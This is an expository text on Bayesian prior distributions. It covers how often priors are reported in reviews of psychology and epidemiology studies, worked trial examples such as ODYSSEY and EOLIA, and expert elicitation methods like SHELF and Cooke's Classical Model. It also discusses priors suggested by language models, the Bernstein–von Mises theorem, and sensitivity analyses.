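The figures for psychology are older and come from *A Systematic Review of Bayesian Articles in Psychology* (van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues, 2017), which covered 1,579 articles from 1990 to 2015. Many were tutorials, simulations or theories of how the mind works, but in 167 articles, researchers fitted regressions or related models to data about people to answer a question in psychology.

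Of the 167 articles that van de Schoot's team reviewed, 31.1% didn't discuss the prior. Another 24% mentioned it but gave too little detail to reproduce it. The team inferred that 8.4% used their software's default priors. They noted that programs such as Mplus, the most popular choice from 2013 onward, automatically set a prior for every parameter, and that many users may not know this. A prior that was informative to some degree appeared in 26.7% of the articles, and two cited expert opinion as its source.

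The reviewers also counted sensitivity analyses:

| How the authors described their prior | Articles | Articles reporting a sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Uninformative | 64 | 12 (19%) |
| Not stated | 73 | 3 (4%) |

The first row has 30 articles, but 26.7% of 167 would be about 45. The table follows the source's wording, which may explain the difference. Only three of the 12 sensitivity analyses in that row were fully described.

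Researchers seem to check the priors that they expect readers to question, but a prior labeled uninformative can still be harmful, especially in a small study. Researchers gave small samples as a reason for using Bayesian methods in 14.4% of the articles. In another 27.5%, they used these methods because the alternatives were hard to compute or gave poor estimates, and in only 12.6% did they mention the chance to use prior information. As in the clinical trials, most researchers used Bayesian methods for reasons other than the prior.

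Epidemiologists were no more open about their priors. *Reporting of Bayesian analysis in epidemiologic research should become more transparent* (2017) covers five major journals from 2005 to 2015. Many authors described their analyses thoroughly but often left out how they had elicited, specified or evaluated their priors.

Software and reporting guidelines have changed since 2015, so both fields may have changed too. None of these reviews covers ecology or economics, and there is no good reason to assume that the percentages apply to those fields.

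### Counting unknowns instead of studies

Berger reports that in his work on computer models, 15 unknowns were treated objectively for each one with an elicited prior. This is one group's experience, reported by the leading advocate of objective priors during an argument about them, but it is useful because the reviews don't count individual unknowns. Turner's team classed a trial as informative if even one quantity had an informative prior. By that standard, an analysis with 15 objective priors and one strong elicited prior would count as informative, although almost all of its priors came from a rule.

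A count of unknowns can also understate the influence of elicited priors. Many of the 15 might be nuisance parameters that hardly affect the answer, while the one elicited quantity decides it. In ODYSSEY, the investigators elicited a prior only for the difference in treatment effect between the larger and smaller children, and that prior changed what they could conclude.

### Why a common prior need not mean a fragile conclusion

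The counts show that most Bayesian trialists don't use anyone's beliefs to set their priors, and that many psychologists wrote little or nothing about theirs. The counts don't measure how often another reasonable prior would have changed the result. Three trials that Turner's team describe in detail illustrate why.

| Trial | Result with the main prior | Result without outside information |
|---|---|---|
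| ODYSSEY, difference in treatment failure among the smaller children | −10 points (−19 to −2) | −18 points (−36 to 2) |
| BIOSTEMI, ratio of stent failure rates | 0.58 (0.40 to 0.84) | 0.62 (0.40 to 0.96) |
| EURO EWING 2012, hazard ratio for relapse, progression or death | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) | The main prior was already vague |

In ODYSSEY, the conclusion depended on borrowing. A conventional analysis of the smaller children's results alone showed that the new treatment was not unacceptably worse, but the interval for the difference included zero. With the elicited prior, the investigators could also conclude that the treatment was better. Borrowing made the estimated benefit smaller, but it strengthened the conclusion by narrowing the interval from 38 points to 17, about as much as enrolling five times as many smaller children would have.

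The BIOSTEMI trial compared two kinds of stent, the small tubes that hold an artery open after a heart attack. Its investigators used a mixture prior that gave half its starting weight to the results of an earlier trial, which let them plan for 625 patients per group instead of 1,111. When they repeated the analysis with vague priors, the probability that the newer stent was better fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%, and their conclusion stayed the same.

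EURO EWING 2012 compared two chemotherapy regimens for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. The investigators used a vague prior and tried no others. The trial's leading clinicians had said they would adopt a regimen that had an 80% chance of being better, and the American regimen had a chance of more than 99%. To lower that probability to 80%, a normal prior for the log hazard ratio, centred on no difference, would need a standard deviation of about 0.045. Someone with that prior would have been 95% sure, before seeing any data, that the true hazard ratio lay between 0.92 and 1.09. Few oncologists could defend such confidence about two quite different regimens, so the conclusion is robust to any reasonable choice of prior.

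Turner's team picked these three trials to illustrate different reasons for using Bayesian methods, so the trials can't show which outcome is typical. Published sensitivity analyses can't either, because too few authors report them and those who do may be the ones with the most reassuring results. Measuring how often the prior matters would require repeating a representative sample of published analyses under other reasonable priors and counting the conclusions that change. But for about two in five of the comparisons that Barret's team reviewed, the authors didn't describe the prior well enough for anyone to repeat even the original analysis.

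## How accurately experts' beliefs can be turned into priors

Subjectivists regret that so few analysts ask experts for their beliefs, but this is a loss only if elicitation produces accurate priors. An elicited prior can be inaccurate because it misstates what the expert believes or because the expert is wrong. Careful questioning can reduce misstatements, but mistaken beliefs can be detected only by comparing experts' answers with the truth.

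### An elicitation from start to finish

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop he ran in July 2014 for a project advising the UK Department of Health. The experts had to judge how much the rate of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, would change by 2035 among people aged 85 and over. He followed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which he developed with Jeremy Oakley:

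1. **Preparation.** Five experts attended, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health. They spent the morning on training, a practice elicitation and a dossier of the evidence. The dossier matters because people rely too much on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily.
2. **Plausible range.** Each expert privately wrote down a lower and an upper limit. The facilitator asks experts to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside their limits. If they would believe the report, they should widen the range.
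3. **Median and quartiles.** Each expert chose a median, a value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The quartiles then divide the range into four parts that the expert considers equally likely.
4. **Discussion.** Software fitted a distribution to each expert's answers. O'Hagan showed the group all five, and the experts explained why they differed.
5. **Group judgement.** The experts agreed on what a rational impartial observer might believe after hearing the discussion. They gave this observer's probabilities for three values that O'Hagan had chosen.
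6. **Fitting and feedback.** The group rejected a Student's t distribution because it was symmetric. They accepted a lognormal distribution shifted to start at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that it ruled out any larger fall, and the experts were content to ignore that possibility.

The optimist in the ten-patient example could have arrived at his prior this way. If he gives a median success rate of 0.60 and quartiles of 0.53 and 0.68, the best-fitting beta distribution is close to Beta(12, 8).

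Training is important because the questions are unfamiliar to experts. The European Food Safety Authority once emailed experts detailed written instructions, and their answers showed that they had not read or not understood them. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial* describes how facilitators for a trial in juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare childhood disease, had experts practise by guessing the proportion of black blocks in a jar of 60 pink and black ones. Each expert then answered a questionnaire alone, and a statistician plotted the answers and helped the expert adjust them until the curve matched their opinion.

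### Why the wording of the questions matters

SHELF asks for quartiles because people are bad at judging small probabilities. O'Hagan asked people on a training course to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow, a journey that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. The answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people treat "95%" as another way of saying "very likely".

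A number in the question can also pull the answer towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. On ten courses, O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people for the probabilities that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million and more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. SHELF therefore has each expert supply all the numbers in the private round.

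Many clinical trial researchers prefer a histogram method, in which experts place chips in bins to show how probable each range of values is. Experts find it easy, but they tend to spread their chips too evenly, so the resulting prior depends on how the facilitator draws the bins. O'Hagan saw a similar effect when he asked how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. People gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7%, but when he split that category in two, the parts added up to 10.4%.

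### Predicting data instead of parameters

Some methods ask experts to predict data, then derive the prior from those predictions. A doctor with no opinion about a log-odds ratio can still say how many of her next ten patients she expects to respond. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials and found general agreement that experts should assess only quantities they could observe.

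Suppose a doctor expects 6 of the next 10 patients to respond, so the mean of her beta prior is 0.6. To find out how firmly she believes this, the statistician asks what she would predict if only 3 of those 10 responded. She says she would expect 5 of the following 10. If her prior is worth n patients, her answer implies

(0.6n + 3)/(n + 10) = 0.5

which gives n = 20, and her prior is Beta(12, 8). If she had said 4 instead of 5, n would be 5 and her prior would be Beta(3, 2). Her answer changes by one patient, but the weight of her prior changes by a factor of four. Questions about data are easier to understand, but this doesn't guarantee a more precise prior.

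Berger noted that the two approaches rarely give the same prior, so a facilitator can ask both kinds of question as a check and show the expert any conflict. But if the expert can't say which answer is better, neither prior clearly represents her beliefs.

### What the expert never said

A median and two quartiles don't determine a distribution, so the analyst has to choose the rest of its shape. Suppose an expert says a treatment effect has a median of 0 and quartiles of −0.5 and 0.5. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.74 fits these answers, and so does a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.5, which has much heavier tails. The table shows what happens when a study then estimates the effect with a standard error of 0.5.

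| | Normal prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| 95th percentile | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Probability of an effect beyond 3 in either direction | 0.005% | 10.5% |
| Posterior mean if the study finds 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Posterior mean if the study finds 4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The choice of prior hardly matters if the study finds an effect of 1. If it finds 4, the normal prior produces a compromise of 2.7, which is 2.5 standard errors below the study's estimate and 3.7 prior standard deviations above the expert's median. With the Cauchy prior, the expert's opinion has almost no influence and the result stays close to the study's estimate. Either result could be reasonable, depending on whether the expert would trust her own judgement or the study, but she was not asked which.

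The facilitator could ask for her 95th percentile, since 1.2 and 3.2 are easy to tell apart, but the taxi experiment suggests that people can't judge such percentiles reliably. The tails of a prior, which matter most after a surprising result, are therefore the hardest part to elicit.

Published elicitations seldom address this problem. According to *Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis*, analysts fitted a standard family of distributions in 81% of 42 articles on clinical trials, which forces the expert's beliefs into a shape chosen in advance. Only one of the publications that Morgan's team reviewed compared several distributions, though SHELF recommends it. When a distribution fitted badly, the analysts often seem to have kept it for mathematical convenience. Berger recommends comparing the result with an objective analysis and, if the two differ substantially,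 checking whether the difference comes from something the expert said or from a feature added for convenience.

Relationships between quantities can create further gaps between experts' beliefs and the prior. An analyst using SHELF can ask for the probability that two quantities will both be above, or both below, their medians. An answer of 2/3 implies a correlation of 0.5 if the analyst assumes normal (Gaussian) dependence. With three quantities, the answers may contradict each other. If A and B have an 80% chance of being on the same side of their medians, and so do B and C, then A and C must have at least a 60% chance, but an expert could easily say 50%. O'Hagan considers such methods unreliable for more than four or five related quantities. He prefers to rewrite the problem in terms of quantities that the experts consider independent. In the 2014 workshop, he needed the number of long-term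 conditions in 2035, so he split it into the current rate, the future population and the change in the rate, and elicited only the last.

### Reaching a consensus or earning a weight

Experts rarely agree, and analysts usually want one prior. SHELF relies on discussion, so that an expert who knows of a relevant study can tell the others about it. But a senior or forceful expert may dominate, or the wish to agree may make the group overconfident. In the 2014 workshop, the group put the probability of a change above 4% at 20%, although only one of the five experts had privately put it below 25%. O'Hagan says that the group had reasons, but the written record doesn't include them.

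Roger Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, questions experts separately and tests them. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for test questions from the expert's own field, called seed variables. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them. The final distribution is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, with weights that depend on two scores.

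The first score measures statistical accuracy. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true values should fall below her 5th percentiles, 45% between there and her medians, 45% between her medians and her 95th percentiles, and 5% above those. For n questions, the method computes

2n × Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ are these four expected shares and sᵢ are the shares observed. The score is the P value of this statistic, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, it is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance.

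The second score, for information, rewards narrow distributions. Halving the width of an expert's 90% intervals roughly doubles it. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table shows three equally informative experts who answer ten questions, with misses falling equally on both sides of their intervals.

| True values outside the expert's 90% intervals | Accuracy score | Weight |
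|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 89% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands, but information scores vary much less, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy with narrow intervals. The standard version of the method also uses the accuracy cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score, and experts below it get no weight.

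Cooke's method has the great advantage of weighting experts by how well they do on test questions. But it assumes that experts who do well on those will also do well on the real questions, and good test questions can be hard to find for a rare disease. O'Hagan also objects that a weighted average isn't anyone's belief. SHELF attributes the prior to an impartial observer, which is a neater account of whose belief it represents, though the observer is fictional.

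O'Hagan says nobody can yet tell which method is more accurate. A proper experiment would assign many real experts at random to different methods and ask them about quantities that later become known. Researchers have considered this impractical, so each method largely reflects its developers' judgement.

### How often experts are right

Experts' intervals are usually too narrow. O'Hagan reports that in some studies, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only about 65% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since researchers who pick facts from an almanac may favor surprising ones. This explanation applies less well to Cooke's data, which come from professional studies with test questions from the experts' own fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed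 49 such studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, which is a poor result because an expert who answered ten questions could score above 0.05 even if two true values fell above her 90% intervals and two fell below.

Some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If differences between experts were due only to luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, compared with two or three expected by chance.

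To see whether weighting helps, researchers calculate the weights from some of the test questions and score the combined distribution on the others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the questions to set the weights and averaged the results over every possible choice of that 80%. Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the 2020 analysis, which extends the same collection.

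Cooke's weights have less of an advantage than these counts suggest. On new questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke's weights won because they gave much narrower distributions, and the comparison, like Cooke's method itself, multiplies accuracy by information. Someone who cares mainly about coverage could reasonably prefer equal weights.

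Earlier tests, which left out one question at a time, gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke consider this method unfair. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands on each side equally often, so both experts deserve the same weight. If the tester leaves out one toss that landed tails, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the combined forecast of tails for that toss drops from 50% to 32%. The objection is sound, but even the better tests measure performance on test questions, not on the quantities the experts were recruited to judge.

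Weighting makes less difference to single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as combining their full distributions with Cooke's weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining them with equal weights. Equal weighting therefore produced errors only about 13% larger than Cooke's method. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for distributions and combining those. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, but the combined distributions had medians close to the true figure of 200 under either weighting.

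The cutoff may also do more harm than good. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 related test questions and then 40 new ones. Without the cutoff, errors under Cooke's weights were 81% to 87% as large as under equal weights, measured by a standard score for quantiles. With the cutoff, one or two experts received almost all the weight, and the improvement over equal weights was small or zero. Real experts may differ from simulated ones, but it is risky to rely on so few people based on 20 questions.

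### When experts disagree

Elicitation went badly in Berger's first large Bayesian analysis, the study of fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters, published in 1993. Some parameters had effectively no data, so his team elicited priors for them from engineers who knew a good deal of statistics. The work was enormously difficult and expensive. The engineers needed extensive training, and some were confused about what a positive correlation meant. Their distributions were at first much too narrow, and different engineers' distributions almost never overlapped.

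If two priors don't overlap, at least one expert has practically ruled out the true value. Without data to correct the mistake, the conclusion depends on which expert the analyst believes. Berger was recalling the project a decade later and gave no counts, but the overconfidence he describes matches Cooke's data. Where data were available, Berger's team spent the engineers' time on improving the model rather than on eliciting priors, which he thinks is usually the better use of experts.

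In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) measured how much such disagreement matters in psychology. They asked six researchers at the University of Amsterdam what a small-to-medium effect looks like in their field. Each researcher distributed chips across ten bins to show how likely they thought different effect sizes were, then adjusted the curve fitted to the chips. Their most probable values for the difference between two group means ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, yet three of the six put more than 70% of their probability above 0.5.

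The team then used each expert's priors to reanalyze 855 t-tests and 855 correlations from published research. For most pairs of experts, the Bayes factors favored the same hypothesis in more than 90% of the tests. The lowest agreement, 77.5%, involved a social psychologist who expected effects close to zero. Experts agreed less often on whether the evidence was strong, meaning a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10. Several pairs agreed in at most 80% of the tests, and the lowest figure was 47%. But no test gave one expert strong evidence for an effect and another strong evidence against it.

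These results are reassuring about the direction of a conclusion but not about its strength. They may also understate real disagreement, because the researchers told all six experts to assume a small to medium positive effect. Experts judging a particular treatment might disagree about whether it works at all. Berger's engineers faced an even harder problem, because there were no data on their parameters to bring their beliefs closer together.

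### Why so few analysts use these methods

Elicitation takes a lot of time from experts and statisticians, and the benefit is uncertain. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, give three main reasons for its limited use, which they consider about equally important:

- There is no accurate and efficient method that works for any model. Many existing methods handle only one kind of model, or one parameter at a time.
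- The software doesn't fit into analysts' usual tools. Someone who builds a model in Stan can't simply open a program that elicits its priors.
- There are few well-known successes, so users don't demand better methods and funders don't pay for them.

They admit that some of this rests on their own experience rather than direct evidence. The reasons reinforce each other, because a convincing success would require software that nobody has built yet. Testing a method also takes skilled people weeks or months of work on realistic problems.

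Trialists who elicit priors often don't follow the recommendations. Only 22 of the 41 publications Morgan's team reviewed reported any training for the experts. More than half used some version of SHELF, but few explained how they fitted the final distribution. Only a minority considered repeating the elicitation with a second group of experts, which would show how much the prior depends on who takes part. SHELF's website says that an untrained facilitator who follows its documents carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation, but O'Hagan's article says the protocol needs an experienced one.

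Priors matter most in rare diseases, because trials are small, but experts also have the least experience with these diseases. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* reports that, for the trial in childhood polyarteritis nodosa, an expert was a specialist who had treated, on average, at least one case every two years. Specialists with so few cases may have little to add to the published evidence, and their priors should probably be wide.

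### Priors from language models

Language models are much quicker to consult than experts. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst explains the problem and the statistical model, and the language model suggests a prior for each parameter. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to obtain priors for a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. This saved weeks of work, and a radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible. The priors from all three models led to nearly the same hazard ratios, which the article contrasts with the usual disagreement among human experts. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

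Comparisons with data are more informative. In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025), a model of side effects in clinical trials predicted at least as well with a language model's priors and 80% of the data as with priors from a meta-analysis and all of the data. *LLM-BI* (2025) found that priors from a language model and priors set by hand gave nearly identical posteriors, but the 100 data points outweighed both priors, so the result is little evidence of their quality. An analyst also risks using data twice if the language model's training text included the results of the study being analysed. A fair test would resemble Cooke's, with questions whose answers became known only after the model's training ended.

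## Estimating an effect: when the data outweigh the prior

Priors from experts, formal rules and software defaults can differ greatly, but the differences often stop mattering once there are enough data. The amount needed depends partly on the question. For example, analysts with different priors may soon agree that a treatment works but still disagree about how well it works.

### Weighting by precision

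In the ten-patient example, the posterior mean was a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion. The same is true for estimates with approximately normal errors, except that the weights are precisions. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the data give an estimate y with standard error s, then

posterior mean = (m/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

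posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) applies this rule one patient at a time. Each new patient adds the same amount to the precision of the data, but the precision of the prior stays fixed, so the prior's share of the total precision keeps falling.

Suppose a trial estimates a log hazard ratio of −0.30 (a hazard ratio of 0.74, in favor of the treatment) with a standard error of 0.15. One analyst uses a flat prior. A sceptic uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15, which means she is 95% sure that the hazard ratio is between 0.75 and 1.34. Her prior and the data are equally precise, so her posterior mean is −0.15, halfway between 0 and −0.30.

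| Data | Prior | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Probability of any benefit | Probability of a hazard ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | Flat | 0.74 (0.55 to 0.99) | 97.7% | 70% |
| Original trial | Sceptical | 0.86 (0.70 to 1.06) | 92.1% | 25% |
| Four times the data, same estimate | Flat | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.86) | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| Four times the data, same estimate | Sceptical | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.90) | Over 99.9% | 60% |

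With four times the data, the standard error halves, and both analysts are almost certain that the treatment helps. But they still disagree about whether it lowers the hazard by at least a fifth.

A larger trial might not repeat the first estimate. If it found −0.15, the estimate would still be two standard errors from zero. The probability of benefit would then be 97.7% with the flat prior and 96.3% with the sceptical one. The analysts would agree more closely than after the original trial, but the one with the flat prior would be no more confident of a benefit.

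### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The precision formula is exact only when both the prior and the errors are normal. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a similar result for many other models. As the number of independent observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance 1/(n × I(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information in one observation. The prior doesn't appear in this limit, so Bayesian credible intervals come to match the usual frequentist confidence intervals.

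The standard version of the theorem has several conditions:

- The number of unknowns stays fixed. Neyman and Scott's laboratory example breaks this condition, because every new specimen adds another unknown true value.
- Enough data could distinguish any value of the unknown quantity from any other.
- The true value isn't at the edge of the possible range. A success rate of exactly zero breaks this condition, and so does a variance of zero between hospitals.
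- The likelihood changes smoothly with the unknown quantity. If observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum, the prior still fades, but the posterior never becomes normal.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around the true value.
- The model is correct. If it is wrong, the posterior usually settles on the value that makes the model fit best, but its intervals may have poor coverage. Analysts with different priors can then agree on a misleading answer.

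In problems with infinitely many unknowns, the data may never outweigh the prior. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when the unknown is a distribution over infinitely many outcomes, the posterior can converge to the wrong distribution even if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the right one.

The theorem also doesn't specify how much data an analyst needs. In a typical problem, the prior's effect on the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the posterior standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the effect measured in posterior standard deviations shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 300 successes in 1,000 patients, the optimist's prior moves the estimate by about 0.4 standard deviations. With a hundred times as much data, 30,000 successes in 100,000 patients, it moves the estimate by about a tenth as much, 0.04 standard deviations.

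### Merging opinions

Philosophers have used related theorems to argue that personal priors are compatible with scientific agreement. Savage considered people who give a positive prior probability to each of a finite number of hypotheses and agree on how probable the data are under each. With enough independent observations that distinguish the hypotheses, these people will almost certainly all become nearly sure of the true one.

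Data can quickly outweigh people's priors, even when those priors are very different. Goldstein's sceptic put the probability that Harry had ESP at one in a thousand. If cheating was impossible, she needed 18 correct calls out of 18 to raise that probability above 95%. Someone who starts at one in a billion needs only 39 out of 39.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. If two people see the same growing record of data, and neither gives zero probability to an event that the other thinks possible, each must be certain that their forecasts of all future data will eventually agree. The condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers events in an endless record. For example, it fails if one person is sure that a success rate is exactly 0.3 and the other has a flat prior, which gives that exact value zero probability.

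The theorem concerns forecasts, so people can still disagree about explanations. A believer in ESP and a sceptic who suspects cheating will both come to expect Harry's next call to be right, but they may never agree on why.

The certainty in these theorems is also relative to each person's own prior. Someone's prior may give zero probability to the sequences of data that would mislead her, but those sequences are still possible. In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that the theorems therefore reveal a kind of overconfidence in Bayesians. His objection is fair, and it is strongest for open-ended questions about infinite sequences. For a scientist with a trial of 250 patients, the more pressing problem is that none of these theorems specifies how much data is enough.

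### Measuring the prior's influence

Because the theorems give no sample size at which the data outweigh the prior, analysts have to check the prior's influence in each problem. Subjective and objective Bayesians agree on this. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Bernardo calling his objective methods part of "a healthy sensitivity analysis" and Goldstein placing such analysis "at the heart of scientific Bayesianism".

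The **effective sample size** of a normal prior is the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. For a trial of n patients, it is n × s²/τ², where s is the standard error of the trial's estimate and τ is the prior's standard deviation. The sceptic's prior in the hazard ratio example therefore carries as much information as one trial of the original size. Effective sample size doesn't depend on where the prior is centred, so a confident enthusiast's prior and a confident sceptic's can have the same one.

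A prior that carries little information about one quantity can also have odd implications for others. A Jeffreys prior for a success rate carries about as much information as one patient, but giving each arm of a trial its own Jeffreys prior implies a 37% chance that the two success rates differ by more than 50 percentage points. Sokolova and colleagues object that drugs reaching phase III typically improve outcomes by only 5 to 10 points. They are right that these priors make implausibly large effects too likely, but they go too far in claiming that most of the probability is on differences near 100 points, since the density is highest at zero.

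**Power-scaling** checks how sensitive the posterior is to the prior and the likelihood without refitting the model, as Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues show in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021). The software reweights each simulated value of θ by p(θ)^(α−1), where p is the prior density and α is the power to which the prior is raised. It then does the same with the likelihood. If the posterior is sensitive to both, the prior and the data may conflict. If it responds to the prior but much less to the likelihood, the data probably contain little information about θ.

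They summarise the change as a number and treat 0.05 or more as a warning. For a normal posterior, a value of 0.05 means that the mean shifts by about 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles or halves.

One of their examples predicts body fat from 13 measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They gave every coefficient a normal prior with standard deviation 1, which seemed reasonable in preliminary checks. The prior's sensitivity value was 0.12 for the wrist coefficient and at most 0.03 for the others. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so a one-centimetre difference in wrist size can go with a larger difference in body fat. This made the prior unintentionally strict for the wrist coefficient. After they rescaled the priors to the data, the wrist estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared. They caution against adjusting priors merely to remove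 warnings, since a conflict with the data may be justified when the prior is based on real knowledge.

Power-scaling can't move a prior's centre without also changing its shape. In the hazard ratio example, squaring the sceptic's prior lowers her probability of benefit from 92.1% to 87.6%, and taking its square root raises it to 94.9%. But an equally confident enthusiast, with a prior centred on −0.30, would report 99.8%, which no power of the sceptic's prior can produce.

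**Bounds over a class of priors** are the lowest and highest answers that any prior in the class can give. In the 1980s, Berger helped develop methods for finding them. In the hazard ratio example, if the class is all normal priors centred on zero with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability of benefit ranges from 87% to 97%. A broader class keeps 90% of the sceptic's prior and lets the other 10% be any distribution. The bounds are then 87% and 94%, and with four times the data the lower bound is above 99.9%.

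Bounds guard against an analyst testing only convenient alternatives, but they depend on the class of priors chosen. A narrow class can leave out a reasonable opposing prior, while a broad one may give bounds that only absurd priors produce. All three measures also assume the form of the statistical model is correct, so they can miss a serious error in the likelihood.

### Twelve newborns

Two trials of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the patient's blood outside the body, show how differently priors can affect estimates of an effect's direction and its size. In a 1985 trial in newborns with a dangerous lung condition, each new patient was more likely to be assigned to the treatment that had done better so far. All 11 babies who received ECMO survived, and the only one who received conventional treatment died.

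Sokolova and colleagues analyse these results with flat priors, then with a Beta(4, 16) prior for survival under conventional treatment, because earlier records suggested about 20% survival. The last row of the table adds results for a sceptic who expects survival to be just as low with ECMO.

| Prior for conventional treatment | Prior for ECMO | Estimated gain in survival | Probability that ECMO is better |
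|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | 59 points | 98.9% |
| Beta(4, 16) | Flat | 73 points | Over 99.9% |
| Beta(4, 16) | Beta(4, 16) | 29 points | 98.9% |

Even with data from only twelve patients, all three analysts are confident that ECMO is better, but their largest estimate of how many more babies it saves is two and a half times the smallest.

### The EOLIA trial

The EOLIA trial tested ECMO in 249 adults with very severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. By day 60, 44 of the 124 patients assigned to early ECMO had died (35%), compared with 57 of the 125 assigned to conventional ventilation (46%), as *Extracorporeal Life Support* reports. The relative risk of death was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.04, P = 0.09). The investigators concluded that early ECMO had not significantly reduced deaths, and commentators disagreed about how to interpret this result.

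In *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability* (2018), Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues reanalysed the trial with priors representing several points of view. The strongly enthusiastic prior was centred on a relative risk of 0.67, the effect the trial was designed to detect, and the moderately enthusiastic prior on 0.78, the effect of gentler ventilation in a classic earlier trial. They also built a prior from three earlier ECMO studies, only one of them randomised, and tried giving those studies less weight.

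| Prior (centre, worth in patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) | Any reduction in deaths | Deaths reduced by at least 10 points | Relative risk below 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative (1.0, almost none) | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 53% | 18% |
| Strongly enthusiastic (0.67, 100) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) | 99% | 65% | 22% |
| Moderately enthusiastic (0.78, 264) | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 51% | 8% |
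| Sceptical (1.0, 100) | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.07) | 93% | 30% | 5% |
| Strongly sceptical (1.0, 264) | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 13% | 0% |
| Earlier studies, full weight | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 79% | 48% |
| Earlier studies, reduced by 50% | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.96) | 99% | 72% | 40% |
| Earlier studies, reduced by 75% | 0.74 (0.56 to 0.98) | 98% | 66% | 36% |

The last column looks wrong for the earlier studies. At full weight, it gives a 48% probability of a value below 0.67. Since the median is 0.71, that would leave only 2% between 0.67 and 0.71, yet 33% lies between 0.71 and 0.80 in the same analysis. The reported interval suggests that the correct figure is about one third.

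Goligher and colleagues consider their strongly sceptical prior the limit of reasonable doubt. It is equivalent to a 264-patient trial that found no difference, and no modern ECMO trial of that size had found this. According to the precision formula, a sceptic's prior would have to be equivalent to such a trial with about 660 patients to bring the probability of any benefit down to 80%.

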